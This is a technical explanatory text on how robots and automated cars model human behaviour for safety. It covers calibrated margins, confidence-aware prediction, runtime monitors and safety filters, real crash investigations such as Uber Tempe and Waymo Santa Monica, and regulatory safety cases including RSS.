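For a failure probability of $\gamma$, the robot needs an extra margin of $\epsilon = (\alpha+\beta)/\gamma$. If $\alpha + \beta$ is 0.01 and the target is 99% safety at each step, $\epsilon$ is 1. At a distance of 2 metres, a $\lambda$ of 0.4 lowers the permitted closing speed from 0.75 to 0.65 metres per second. Adding the extra margin lowers it further, to 0.40 metres per second.

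The experiments don't appear to include this extra margin, since the published algorithm for running the robot uses only $\lambda$. The paper also equates its setting of $\alpha = 0.01$ with $\gamma = 0.99$. But $\gamma$ is the failure probability in the theorem, so that setting would guarantee safety only 1% of the time.

The researchers tested the robot in 100 simulated head-on encounters with one person, who passed on a random side, and in 500 runs through a crowd. They compared a fixed margin with one that a small neural network adjusted to the situation.

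| Method | Head-on: collisions | Head-on: reached goal | Crowd: collisions | Crowd: reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier rule without a margin | 16% | 100% | 38.8% | 96.4% |
| Fixed margin | 0% | 14% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Adjusted margin | 2% | 78% | 3.0% | 84.8% |

The adjusted margin prevented most of the collisions while still letting the robot reach its goal in most runs. This is good evidence that adapting the margin to the situation helps in these simulations. The results don't support the 99% figure, however. Gonzales and colleagues say the robot fell slightly short of it, and they attribute the shortfall to errors in the neural network, which the theorem doesn't cover. In the crowd, the robot with the adjusted margin violated its safety constraint at a rate of 53.2%, although most violations did not lead to a collision.

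Even a true 99% guarantee at each step would be weak over a whole encounter, as other per-step guarantees are. If the 80 steps of a head-on run were independent, at least one would fail in about 55% of runs.

The program generated the calibration data by simulating people with the learned human model, so the margin can't reflect how real people differ from that model. The pedestrian recordings used to train the crowd model contained no robots. The robot also followed a different controller during calibration than in the tests, which could change how people react.

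### Average coverage and the rare encounter

The conformal guarantee limits how often a margin fails overall, but not which drivers it fails for. Suppose all the assumptions hold and a margin covers exactly 95% of encounters. If the driver is looking at a phone in 2% of encounters, the margin could fail in every one of those and still reach 95% overall by covering 96.9% of the rest.

The robot's own choices can concentrate the misses further. Suppose a car merges only when its model predicts that the other driver will make room, which happens in 10% of encounters. These may be the encounters in which the model is too optimistic. If the margin fails in 5% of all encounters and every failure occurs during a merge, it fails in half of all merges.

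One remedy is to calibrate separately for each kind of encounter. With a union bound, a 95% margin across ten steps for distracted drivers needs at least 199 recorded encounters with such drivers. If 2% of drivers are distracted, the engineer needs about 10,000 encounters in total. The car also has to recognise that a driver is distracted before it merges in front of her.

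## Monitoring the human model while the system runs

A runtime monitor for a human model compares each prediction with what the person then does, so that the robot can become more cautious when the two disagree. The monitor can catch errors that nobody measured in advance, but only if the disagreement appears while the robot still has time to react.

### The rationality coefficient as a measure of trust

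The noisily rational model already has a parameter that can serve this purpose, the rationality coefficient $\beta$. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) treats $\beta$ as the robot's confidence in its model of the human. When a pedestrian steps around a spill that the robot can't see, a lower $\beta$ gives better predictions because it spreads probability over more directions.

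The robot keeps a probability $b(\beta)$ for each of about ten values of $\beta$. After each observed action $u_H$ in state $x_H$, it applies Bayes' rule:

$$b^{t+1}(\beta) \propto P(u_H^t \mid x_H^t, \beta)\, b^t(\beta)$$

It then averages its predictions over the values of $\beta$, weighted by these probabilities.

Suppose there are only two values, and a pedestrian can step north, south, east or west. The trusted model expects her to go north. It gives that direction a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest equally, so each other direction gets 0.033. The fallback has $\beta = 0$ and gives each direction 0.25. The robot starts with a trust of 0.80 in the first model, and she steps east. Its trust becomes

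$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.033}{0.80 \times 0.033 + 0.20 \times 0.25} \approx 0.35$$

| | Trust in the model | Predicted chance of a step north | Predicted chance of a step east |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 77% | 8% |
| After one step east | 0.35 | 48% | 17% |
| After two steps east | 0.07 | 29% | 24% |

Old evidence can make this update dangerously slow. Each step north multiplies the odds in favour of the trusted model by 3.6, and each unexpected step divides them by 7.5. If she has taken 20 steps north, trust falls below one half only after 14 unexpected steps. Fisac and colleagues therefore move the probabilities back towards equality between observations. If the robot does this by averaging them with an even split that has 5% of the weight, trust never rises above about 0.97 before a new observation, and two unexpected steps bring it down to about 0.32.

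### Time to notice and time to brake

If the pedestrian takes two steps a second, the robot needs one second to observe two unexpected steps. A delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in that second, and another 0.6 metres while braking to a stop at 2 metres per second squared. A car moving at 10 metres per second covers 10 metres before it lowers its confidence in its model of the pedestrian, and another 8.3 metres while braking to a stop at 6 metres per second squared.

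In the lane change, the woman in the left-hand lane has to begin braking within three quarters of a second. Measuring her speed more often is of limited help, because even an attentive driver takes time to react. If attentive drivers need at least half a second, the measurements before then look the same whether or not she has seen the car. That leaves a quarter of a second in which her speed could show whether she has, and by then the car is already in front of her.

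A robot that stops trusting the model also doesn't prepare for the worst case. With $\beta = 0$, the fallback predicts random steps, which mostly cancel out. It gives her a $0.25^4$, or 0.4%, chance of taking four steps east in a row. Fisac and colleagues allowed their planner a collision probability of 1%, so a robot with that threshold could plan to be four steps east of her just when she would get there by walking straight east. Bajcsy describes a more cautious method, which uses the model only to rule out very unlikely actions and then guards against all the others.

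Fisac and colleagues' planner makes another optimistic approximation by taking the highest collision probability at any single moment as the probability for the whole path. If ten moments each carry a 1% risk, the total could be as high as 10%, but the planner would use 1%. They acknowledge this and argue that constant replanning reduces the danger.

### Replayed walks and a simulated drone

To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated quadcopter flew across the same room. They compared the adaptive coefficient with a low fixed value of 0.05 and a high fixed value of 10.

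When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew, all three versions performed about equally well. When people had to avoid a coffee spill the robot didn't know about, the adaptive version usually kept further away from them than either fixed version and reached its goal sooner. In a third set of walks, people went to two known goals and then to an unknown one. All three versions kept similar distances from them, but the adaptive version was several seconds faster.

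These results were an early sign that monitoring a model can improve both safety and speed. However, the recorded walkers could not react to the drone, which matches the paper's assumption that people ignore it. The drone's planning model also had a top speed of 0.25 metres per second, so the drone had far more time to revise its plan than a car would.

### Drivers who lead and drivers who follow

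If a monitor's human model assumes that people ignore the robot, the monitor will lower its confidence in the model whenever someone makes room for the robot. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to drivers who respond to the robot car. It models the human driver as either a follower, who adapts to the robot's plan, or a leader, who expects the robot to adapt. The monitor estimates the driver's role and the rationality coefficient together.

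It then removes any human trajectory with a probability below 0.001 and finds the hardest braking, acceleration and steering in the rest. These limits determine a backward reachable set, and a safety controller takes over from the planner at the edge of that set. If the driver fits neither role, the estimated coefficient falls, fewer trajectories are removed, and the set grows back towards the one that allows every physically possible action.

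Tian and colleagues tested this in simulation with drivers who followed the model exactly, followed it noisily, or kept their controls constant, as a distracted person might. Each number below comes from 20 interactions.

| Simulated driver | Roundabout: override rate with the full set | Roundabout: with the adaptive set | Highway: override rate with the full set | Highway: with the adaptive set |
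|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Follows it noisily | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

The override rate measures how often the safety controller took over. The paper defines it as a number of time steps but discusses it as a percentage. The adaptive set greatly reduced interventions around cooperative drivers and made little difference around distracted ones, which is what the designers wanted.

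Neither method caused a collision in these tests, but with only 20 interactions per test, that result is consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 14%. Two further tests give better evidence of why the method works. Without the confidence estimate, the car collided with the distracted driver in 25% of roundabout interactions. With the confidence estimate and a model in which drivers ignore the robot, there were no collisions, but the override rate for cooperative drivers rose from 4.7 to 24.7.

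Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 pairs of vehicles from real traffic. The adaptive set was smaller than the full one and flagged fewer interactions as unsafe, although some ordinary human driving still violated it. The reward weights and the 200 pairs came from the same dataset, so the replay doesn't show how the monitor would perform in a different city.

The simulated distracted drivers ignored the robot from the start, so the monitor had time to detect this. A driver who cooperates at first and then looks at her phone would be a harder test.

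### Whether an adapting model can learn in time

An engineer can calculate how long a monitor needs before building the robot. Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, treat the learning algorithm as a dynamical system, the kind of mathematical object that engineers use to describe a moving car. The current estimate $\hat\theta$ takes the place of the car's position, and the person's actions take the place of steering:

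$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = f_L\big(\hat\theta_{\text{old}},\; x_H,\; u_H\big)$$

Here $f_L$ is one update of the learning algorithm, such as one application of Bayes' rule. This equation and the one for the person's movement form a joint system. Reachability analysis of that system can find which estimates the robot could reach, and when.

In the walking example, the estimate is the robot's trust. Suppose the robot should abandon the model once it is 90% sure the model is wrong. This takes at least two unexpected steps if trust starts at 0.80, and at least four if it starts at 0.99. These are best cases because they assume every step she takes is unexpected.

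Bajcsy and colleagues calculated this best case for a pedestrian in a simulated bookstore, where the robot's model assumed that she was heading for the door. The robot observed her about every 0.45 seconds and began undecided about whether its model was right. Depending on where she started, it needed 0.9 to 2.72 seconds (two to six observations) to become 90% sure that the model was wrong. Detection was faster in open space, where she could walk directly away from the door and so provide clear evidence, than in a tight corner, where every path she could take was also a plausible way to the door. Detection also took longer when the robot began inclined to trust its model.

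A designer can use these times to set speeds and clearances. A robot moving at 1 metre per second in the tight corner may travel 2.7 metres before it is possible to detect that its model has failed, so it has to drive more slowly there or leave more room from the start.

The worst case is useful for planning. At an intersection, a car might prepare for an oncoming driver to go straight or turn left, then commit to one prediction after a set time. Bajcsy and colleagues calculated the longest time the driver could keep the car from reaching 90% certainty while still completing her manoeuvre. They compared committing after that time with committing after a third of a second and with preparing for both throughout. The table gives averages for the runs in which the car began undecided.

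| When the car commits | Smallest distance between the cars | Distance left to the car's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.73 m | 6.88 m |
| After 0.33 seconds | −0.76 m | 6.10 m |
| After the worst-case learning time | 0.55 m | 3.42 m |

A negative distance means that the cars overlapped. Waiting for the worst-case time avoided this on average and brought the car much closer to its goal. But the standard deviation of the smallest distance was 0.77 metres, larger than the average, so the averages don't rule out contact in individual runs. The worst-case time also depends on how misleading a driver can be, which the researchers limited by excluding any action that their model gave a probability below 0.27 given her true goal.

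The same analysis shows whether adjusting a model can make it fit a person's behaviour at all. In another test, the robot adjusted a weight representing how much a person cared about reaching a goal compared with avoiding obstacles. When it started by assuming that she mostly cared about obstacles, it took about 4.7 seconds to learn that she mostly cared about the goal. From a better starting value, it could learn any of the weights in under 2.2 seconds. If her behaviour depends on something outside the model, such as a phone call, no weight will explain it, and the robot can only learn that the model is unreliable.

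These calculations have so far covered models with one or two unknown numbers. *StROL* (2023) extends the approach by changing the learning rule so that it still works when people give the robot clumsy or misleading input.

### Filters that override the planner

A safety filter checks each action that the planner proposes and replaces it if the system is too close to danger. In its simplest form, it switches to a fallback action when a safety value $V$ falls below a threshold $\delta$:

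$$u_R = \begin{cases} \text{the planner's action} & \text{if } V(\text{next state}) \ge \delta\\ \text{the fallback action} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Tian and colleagues' safety controller and the shields for robot arms are filters of this kind. Other filters correct the planner's action gradually as danger approaches, using the control barrier functions that Gonzales and colleagues calibrated.

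*Safety with Agency* (2025) describes how filters for use around people have progressed. Early ones guarded against the worst possible human action. Later ones adapted to what the robot had learned about the person, or let the planner anticipate the filter and so avoid abrupt interventions. The paper's own filter, for motor racing, works on a human driver's controls and changes her actions as little as possible.

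*CSF* (2026) tested a filter on a humanoid robot that had begun to punch or kick an object. When a person came into view, the filter kept the part of the movement already carried out and redirected the rest, so the robot didn't complete the strike.

### Barrier functions learned from people

Experts usually define the boundary that a filter protects by hand. *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead lets ordinary users demonstrate it. Its system, SECURE, learns a function $h$ that should be positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Demonstrating a collision could injure someone, so users show the system *near-dangerous* states, for example by holding an arm as close to the stationary robot as they would tolerate.

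The near-dangerous states have to surround the dangerous ones completely, so that the robot can't reach a dangerous state without first passing through a near-dangerous one. If a user shows the robot the space in front of her but forgets the space behind her, the boundary has a gap.

While the robot works, SECURE samples a batch of actions from its learned controller and discards those that would make $h$ fall too fast. It averages the remaining actions to stay close to what the controller would have done. If too few actions are safe, it searches more widely.

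Yang and colleagues compared SECURE with a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning that has no filter. In a simulation with 16 randomly moving cars, SECURE reduced the rate of dangerous events from 75.4% to 4.2%, with about the same success rate. In ten runs of a real cutting task beside a person's arm, the robot caused a dangerous event every time without the filter and never with SECURE.

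Twelve people then taught a robot to serve coffee while they reached for a book. They gave the highest ratings to the combination of a controller trained on everyone's demonstrations and a safety boundary trained on their own, but the differences were not statistically significant. One participant said that the personal boundary matched her comfort zone exactly, and another complained that the shared one seemed to aim the cup at her face.

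The method works well in these tasks but doesn't prove safety. In a test with a known boundary, the learned function classified 4.1% of the unsafe states as safe. Yang and colleagues claim only "empirical safety assurances". They also report strong performance with up to half of the training labels wrong. This result is hard to interpret because labels flipped at random half the time would contain no information about safety.

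### What a filter assumes about the person

A filter has to predict what happens after the robot acts, so it contains its own human model, even if that model is only a limit on how fast people move. The filter in Pandya and Liu's *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) updates its human model during the interaction and leaves a margin of three standard deviations, for a safety probability of at least 99.7%. This probability holds only if the model estimates the variation in the person's movement correctly. If the true standard deviation is twice the estimate, the chance of a movement beyond the margin in the dangerous direction rises from about 0.1% to 6.7%.

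Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, measured how much a filter depends on its beliefs about a person. In a simulation, a car met someone crossing the road who could be a pedestrian or a Segway rider, heading for one of nine places. The filter excluded any possibility with a sufficiently low estimated probability and guarded only against actions consistent with the remaining possibilities.

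This filter kept the car safe in 94.3% of 1,000 runs against an opponent trained to cause trouble, and the car completed its task in 99.8%. With a filter that assumed the person might take any action at any time, the car stayed safe in 77.7% of runs and completed its task in 37.6%. An exact worst-case filter should have been at least as safe as the first, but both filters were neural-network approximations, so neither guaranteed safety.

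Hu then ran 20,000 simulations from states that the filter classified as safe. In 475 of them, the person did something that the filter had ruled out, and 338 of those runs (71%) ended in a safety violation, compared with about 0.5% of the other runs. The opponent had learned to cause such errors by moving in ways that kept the car uncertain between the possibilities.

The proposed remedy is to use the filter only where it is likely to be right about the person. A classifier uses the starting situation to predict whether the filter will rule out something the person goes on to do. If it predicts this, the system hands control to a human driver or a more cautious filter. This reduced the number of unsafe runs from 438 to 107 in 20,000 and raised the certified safety level from 97.34% to 99.21%. Wrong beliefs about the person were still present in 101 of the 107 failures.

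The certificate covers only the opponent used in the simulations. It also assumes that the filter's interventions don't change how people behave. The same assumption causes difficulty when a robot adds a margin to its predictions.

### Late alarms and unsafe stops

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends guarding against late alarms by specifying the signal, the threshold, the required response and its deadline for every assumption the system monitors. For the lane change, the assumption is that the driver brakes within three quarters of a second, and the deadline is the last moment the car can return to its own lane. If the monitor can't meet that deadline, the car needs a larger gap before it starts to merge.

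The fallback response can also be dangerous. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) points out that a robot may spill a hot drink if it brakes abruptly or lose its balance if it freezes. A car that stops in fast traffic endangers the driver behind it. Engineers therefore have to check the fallback against human behaviour too.

A monitor and its fallback may also fail together. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a shared fault in sensing, modelling or timing can invalidate both the decision to allow an action and the assumptions behind the fallback. If the camera misses a pedestrian, the predictor makes no prediction about her, so the monitor detects no error and the filter does nothing to avoid her.

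### The cost of false alarms

Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, study the trade-off between fast detection and false alarms. They start from a standard method called CUSUM, which adds up evidence that prediction errors have changed:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{g(e_t)}{f(e_t)}\right)$$

Here $e_t$ is the latest error, $f$ is the distribution of errors in familiar situations, and $g$ is the distribution after a change. The alarm goes off when $S_t$ reaches a threshold.

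In the walking example, an unexpected step adds 2.01 and an expected one subtracts 1.28. With a threshold of 4, two unexpected steps in a row set off the alarm. A pedestrian who follows the trusted model exactly still takes an unexpected step 10% of the time, so she would cause a false alarm about every 110 steps, or roughly once a minute. Raising the threshold to 6 makes false alarms about nine times rarer, but the monitor then usually needs a third unexpected step, which takes another half second.

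Guo and Su found that prediction errors in familiar traffic switch between a low and a high level. The high level accounted for 6% to 42% of errors, depending on the predictor and the dataset. A monitor with one fixed threshold will therefore tend to give false alarms on busy streets or react slowly on quiet ones. Their method estimates the current level and adjusts the threshold, which reduced both detection delays and false alarms in their tests. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) applies the same idea, ignoring routine switches between levels, and adds guarantees on the detection delay and the false-alarm rate.

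Ignoring routine switches makes sense for detecting unfamiliar conditions, such as snow at an intersection, but less sense for deciding whether a particular merge is safe. In the highway recordings, high-error periods tended to occur during lane changes and merging, so the monitor treats large errors as normal in the manoeuvres where accurate predictions matter most for planning.

### When a wrong model fits until the dangerous moment

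The woman in the left-hand lane may drive at a steady 30 metres per second for a minute before the car merges. The model predicts this correctly, so the monitor's trust in it rises. In the walking example, ten expected steps without any forgetting raise trust from 0.80 to above 0.99999. But a driver on her phone can also hold a steady speed, so the minute of data confirms that the model can predict cruising but gives almost no evidence about whether she will brake.

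To solve this problem, the monitor has to compare the hypothesis that the driver is attentive with the hypothesis that the driver is distracted, and count only observations that are more likely under one than the other. There may be no such observations before the merge, in which case trust in the model should stay at its initial level. Forgetting old evidence doesn't help, because the recent evidence is just as uninformative. Comparing the model with random behaviour doesn't help either, because steady driving will always fit the model better.

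The car can create such an observation by nudging towards the left-hand lane and watching for a response, as Sadigh's later planner does. If the driver doesn't respond, the car can stay in its lane. A response shows only that she was paying attention during the nudge, and she may look down again before the car moves across.

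## Making the safety case for a deployed system

On 14 February 2016, a Google self-driving car in Mountain View, California, moved into the path of a city bus because its software predicted that the bus would yield. The car had moved to the right-hand edge of a wide lane to prepare for a turn, but sandbags near a storm drain blocked its way. It stopped, let some vehicles pass, then began to angle back towards the middle of the lane at about 2 miles per hour. The bus, travelling at 15 miles per hour, didn't slow down, and the car struck its side. The software predicted that the bus would yield because the car was ahead of it, according to Google's account, *Scenes from the streets* (2016), which appears on the blog of its successor, Waymo. Nobody was hurt, according to CBS News' *DMV*, a wire story about the accident report.

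Google changed the software so that it treats buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield than other traffic. Google also ran the incident and thousands of variations through its simulator.

The test driver did not catch this error because he or she, watching the bus in the mirror, had also expected it to slow or stop. The situation was also partly new, because Google had begun only a few weeks earlier to teach its cars to hug the right-hand side of wide lanes before turning, as human drivers do. That gave the cars a new reason to merge back from the kerb, and the prediction about yielding had probably been tested little in that situation.

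In the second crash, on the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the software predicted movement. The software gave each object a typical goal based on its type. For example, the goal of a vehicle in a lane was normally to continue along that lane, but the software assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still use the woman's movement to predict that she would cross, but only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

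The system classified her at various times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it ignored her earlier positions, so it predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane.

The radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away. Even with its limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake, the car could have stopped from 44 miles per hour in about 41 metres. But it identified the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had designed the car to wait one more second before braking, and the car gave the operator no alert during that second. It was travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit her.

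Uber relied on the operator to deal with emergencies. This was also a model of human behaviour, because it assumed the operator would watch the road continuously and take over without being told. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

People at Uber had evidence against both assumptions. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians while the software was driving, and their training included dummies that crossed away from crosswalks. In the eleven months to February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy.

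After the crash, Uber added midblock crossing to the possible goals its software considered for pedestrians and had the software keep an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed. It also removed the one-second delay, kept Volvo's own emergency braking switched on, put a second operator back in the car, and cut the maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the newer software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. The simulation is good evidence that the changes fix this failure, but because the engineers already knew exactly how the pedestrian would move, it is little evidence of how the software would handle other behaviour that its list of goals leaves out.

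### Where the human model enters the argument

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. The argument starts with an overall claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The evidence supports a claim only if certain premises hold, many of them about people.

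If Uber had written "pedestrians cross at crosswalks, or the software recognises them as pedestrians throughout" into such an argument, any of its operators could have pointed out the problem. The methods in the earlier sections all bring premises of this sort with them:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Premise about people |
|---|---|---|
| A search finds no crash within an error bound of 0.1 | The lane change tolerates errors of that size | No real driver's reward lies further than that from the learned one |
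| A reachability proof | A collision is impossible | Nobody brakes harder than the assumed limit |
| A conformal margin | The margin covers 95% of encounters | Drivers react to the new software as they did to the old |
| A runtime monitor with a fallback | The car responds when a prediction fails | The person's behaviour reveals the error in time |
| A simulated crash rate | The car is safer than a human driver | Simulated drivers behave dangerously as often as real ones |

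A safety case can also go wrong when it combines pieces of evidence that share a premise. Suppose the planner mispredicts the other driver in one merge in 100, and the monitor misses one misprediction in 100. If these failures were independent, both would occur in one merge in 10,000. But if half the mispredictions involve distracted drivers, who give the monitor nothing to detect until it is too late, both occur in at least one merge in 200.

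### Crash rates from simulated traffic

Developers can't easily measure a new car's crash rate on the road before they release it. To show with 95% confidence that it crashes no more than once per 10 million miles, they would need about 30 million miles without a crash, and a major software update could invalidate the result. So they also estimate the rate in simulation:

$$\text{crashes per mile} = \sum_k n_k\,c_k$$

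Here $n_k$ is how often situation $k$ occurs per mile, and $c_k$ is the chance that it ends in a crash. The simulated drivers affect both numbers through how often they cut in and what they do afterwards.

Suppose a simulator produces one crash per 10 million miles, and every crash follows an aggressive cut-in. If real drivers cut in aggressively three times as often as simulated drivers do, and each cut-in carries the same risk, the real rate is one crash per 3.3 million miles. If real cut-ins are also tight enough to double the risk of each, the rate is one per 1.7 million miles. If only half the simulated crashes follow cut-ins, tripling the frequency of cut-ins alone gives one crash per 5 million miles.

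More simulation won't reveal the error, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the simulator's crash rate. Ten billion simulated miles would produce about 1,000 crashes and a 95% confidence interval for that rate from one per 9.4 million miles to one per 10.7 million.

The frequency of cut-ins is much easier to check than the frequency of crashes. If the simulator produces one aggressive cut-in per 1,000 miles and real traffic produces three, the developer should see about 30 in 10,000 miles of road driving instead of 10. The developer should count them in the automated car's logs, because people may cut in front of it more readily than in front of a human driver. The risk of each cut-in is harder to check because it depends on what the other driver does next. The developer can at least compare how often simulated and real cut-ins lead to hard braking.

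The evidence on the realism of simulated road users is mixed. In the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public contest Waymo has run since 2023, a model sees about a second of recorded traffic and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. It scores well if those versions make what really happened look likely. This is a better test than distance error because it covers collisions and interactions between vehicles. But a model could do well on eight-second clips of mostly ordinary traffic and still get the rate of aggressive cut-ins wrong by a factor of three.

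Less encouragingly, the neural-network drivers tested by Jiang and colleagues and the fitted driver model tested by Siebinga and colleagues crashed far more often than people do, so a developer who used them would probably overestimate the crash rate. That overestimate can hide a model's errors about rare, skilful or deliberate aggression, even though it may look like a safe mistake. It also tempts the developer to tone the drivers down until the results look reasonable.

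### The competent driver

Some safety cases compare the car with an idealised human driver instead of estimating a crash rate. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, includes a model of how a competent driver responds when another vehicle cuts in. The driver notices the other vehicle once it has moved 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. Braking then takes 0.6 seconds to reach its maximum of 0.774 times the acceleration due to gravity. The model helps assessors separate cut-ins that a competent driver could handle from those where the driver would still crash. The system must handle every cut-in of the first kind.

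If timing starts when the car appears 10 metres ahead of the woman in the lane change, then under the model she closes 5.75 metres of that gap before she begins to brake and about 3 metres more while braking. She avoids the car by 1.2 metres. By this standard, the crash in the opening example would be her failure.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles under which automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a standard expressed in words rather than reaction times. A careful driver also slows down before any danger is visible, which a model of reaction times leaves out. That omission became the main point of dispute after a collision in Santa Monica, California.

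On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near a school. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large sport utility vehicle. The Waymo was travelling at 17 miles per hour where the limit was 25, but it was only about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mile-per-hour zone. The girl reported minor injuries.

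Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that its car braked to under 6 miles per hour before it hit someone, and that, according to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14. An impact at 14 miles per hour has more than five times the energy of one at 6, so if the model is right, the car's faster reaction made a real difference.

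The model is called NIEON, for a driver who is not impaired and always has eyes on the conflict. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, objects that it only covers what happens once the danger is visible. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that a careful driver would have expected children to appear during school drop-off and adjusted to that risk. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he points out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Missy Cummings, a former government safety adviser, told Axios that Waymo should release video to show what the child was doing before she emerged.

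A rough calculation supports Koopman's point about speed. Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever the starting speed. The distance in which the car slowed from 17 miles per hour to 6 would therefore have been enough to stop it from just under 16. At 15, the limit that had applied 40 feet earlier, it would have stopped in time, assuming that the child ran the same path and the car began braking at the same distance. Waymo's comparison can't show this, because both drivers in it face the same situation and so approach at the same speed.

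However, the car was driving 8 miles per hour below the limit. Waymo didn't say in its short statement whether the car had slowed down because of the school or was still accelerating after a turn. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the car showed appropriate caution. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary report in March.

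Koopman makes the same criticism of another robotaxi company, Zoox. One of its cars hit an opening door six days before the Santa Monica collision, and Zoox called the contact unavoidable. Koopman asks whether a careful driver would have expected someone in a parked car to open a door and moved over or slowed down. Both disputes are about the human model used as the reference driver, which needs expectations about children and people in parked cars as well as a reaction time.

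Whether a deployed system is judged safe can depend on which human driver it is compared with. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* contrasts the average driver, an average that includes the worst drivers on the road, with Waymo's attentive driver and Koopman's careful one. A parent quoted in Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* had the first comparison in mind when she described distracted and speeding human drivers as the most persistent threat to children. She may well be right, but the Waymo car in that crash may still have approached too fast.

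### The 2026 UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that sets international vehicle rules adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the regulation requires manufacturers to present a safety case and run a safety management system. Official drafting documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, give it the number 185. The forum also adopted a parallel Global Technical Regulation. Its proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), calls for simulation, track and real-road tests, and for monitoring after deployment.

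The rules' standard is that a system should be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but they don't specify who that driver is or set a single performance figure, such as a maximum crash rate. In May, the UK proposed guidance under which manufacturers would have to explain how they determine and apply that level of safety. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the proposal would allow either a reference driver or an approach based on the system's behaviour.

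This flexibility is reasonable, since a reaction-time model that suits a motorway would be poorly suited to a school street. But two manufacturers could then meet the same requirement with very different driver models. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, describes the rules as a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

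### Fixed assumptions about other people

A developer can also leave out the learned model and state fixed limits on what other people will do. The best-known scheme for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed in 2017. It turns rules such as "don't hit the car in front" and "don't cut in recklessly" into formulas. The safe distance between two cars travelling in the same direction is

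$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

or zero if this is negative. The rear car travels at $v_r$, may accelerate at up to $a$ during its response time $\rho$, and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The front car travels at $v_f$ and brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$.

Suppose the automated car follows another, both travelling at 25 metres per second. The automated car takes half a second to respond, during which it accelerates at up to 3 metres per second squared, and then brakes at 6. If the driver ahead brakes at no more than 8, the safe distance is about 32 metres. The only inputs that describe the car ahead are its speed and its hardest braking.

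When the automated car merges, the woman behind becomes the rear driver, and most of the constants describe her. If she travels at 30 metres per second, takes a second to respond and otherwise has the same limits, the car needs a gap of 83 metres before it moves across. The interaction-aware planner accepted a gap of 10 metres. Much of the difference arises because RSS also allows for the automated car having to brake hard straight after the merge.

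Critics object that such gaps are rare in dense traffic, and that smaller constants would restore the traffic flow but lose the guarantee. Supporters reply that everyone can see the constants and argue about them, which is harder with the weights of a neural network. A regulator could set the values, and a developer could check them against recordings. This is a strong reply, but it implies that RSS still relies on a human model, reduced to a few limits.

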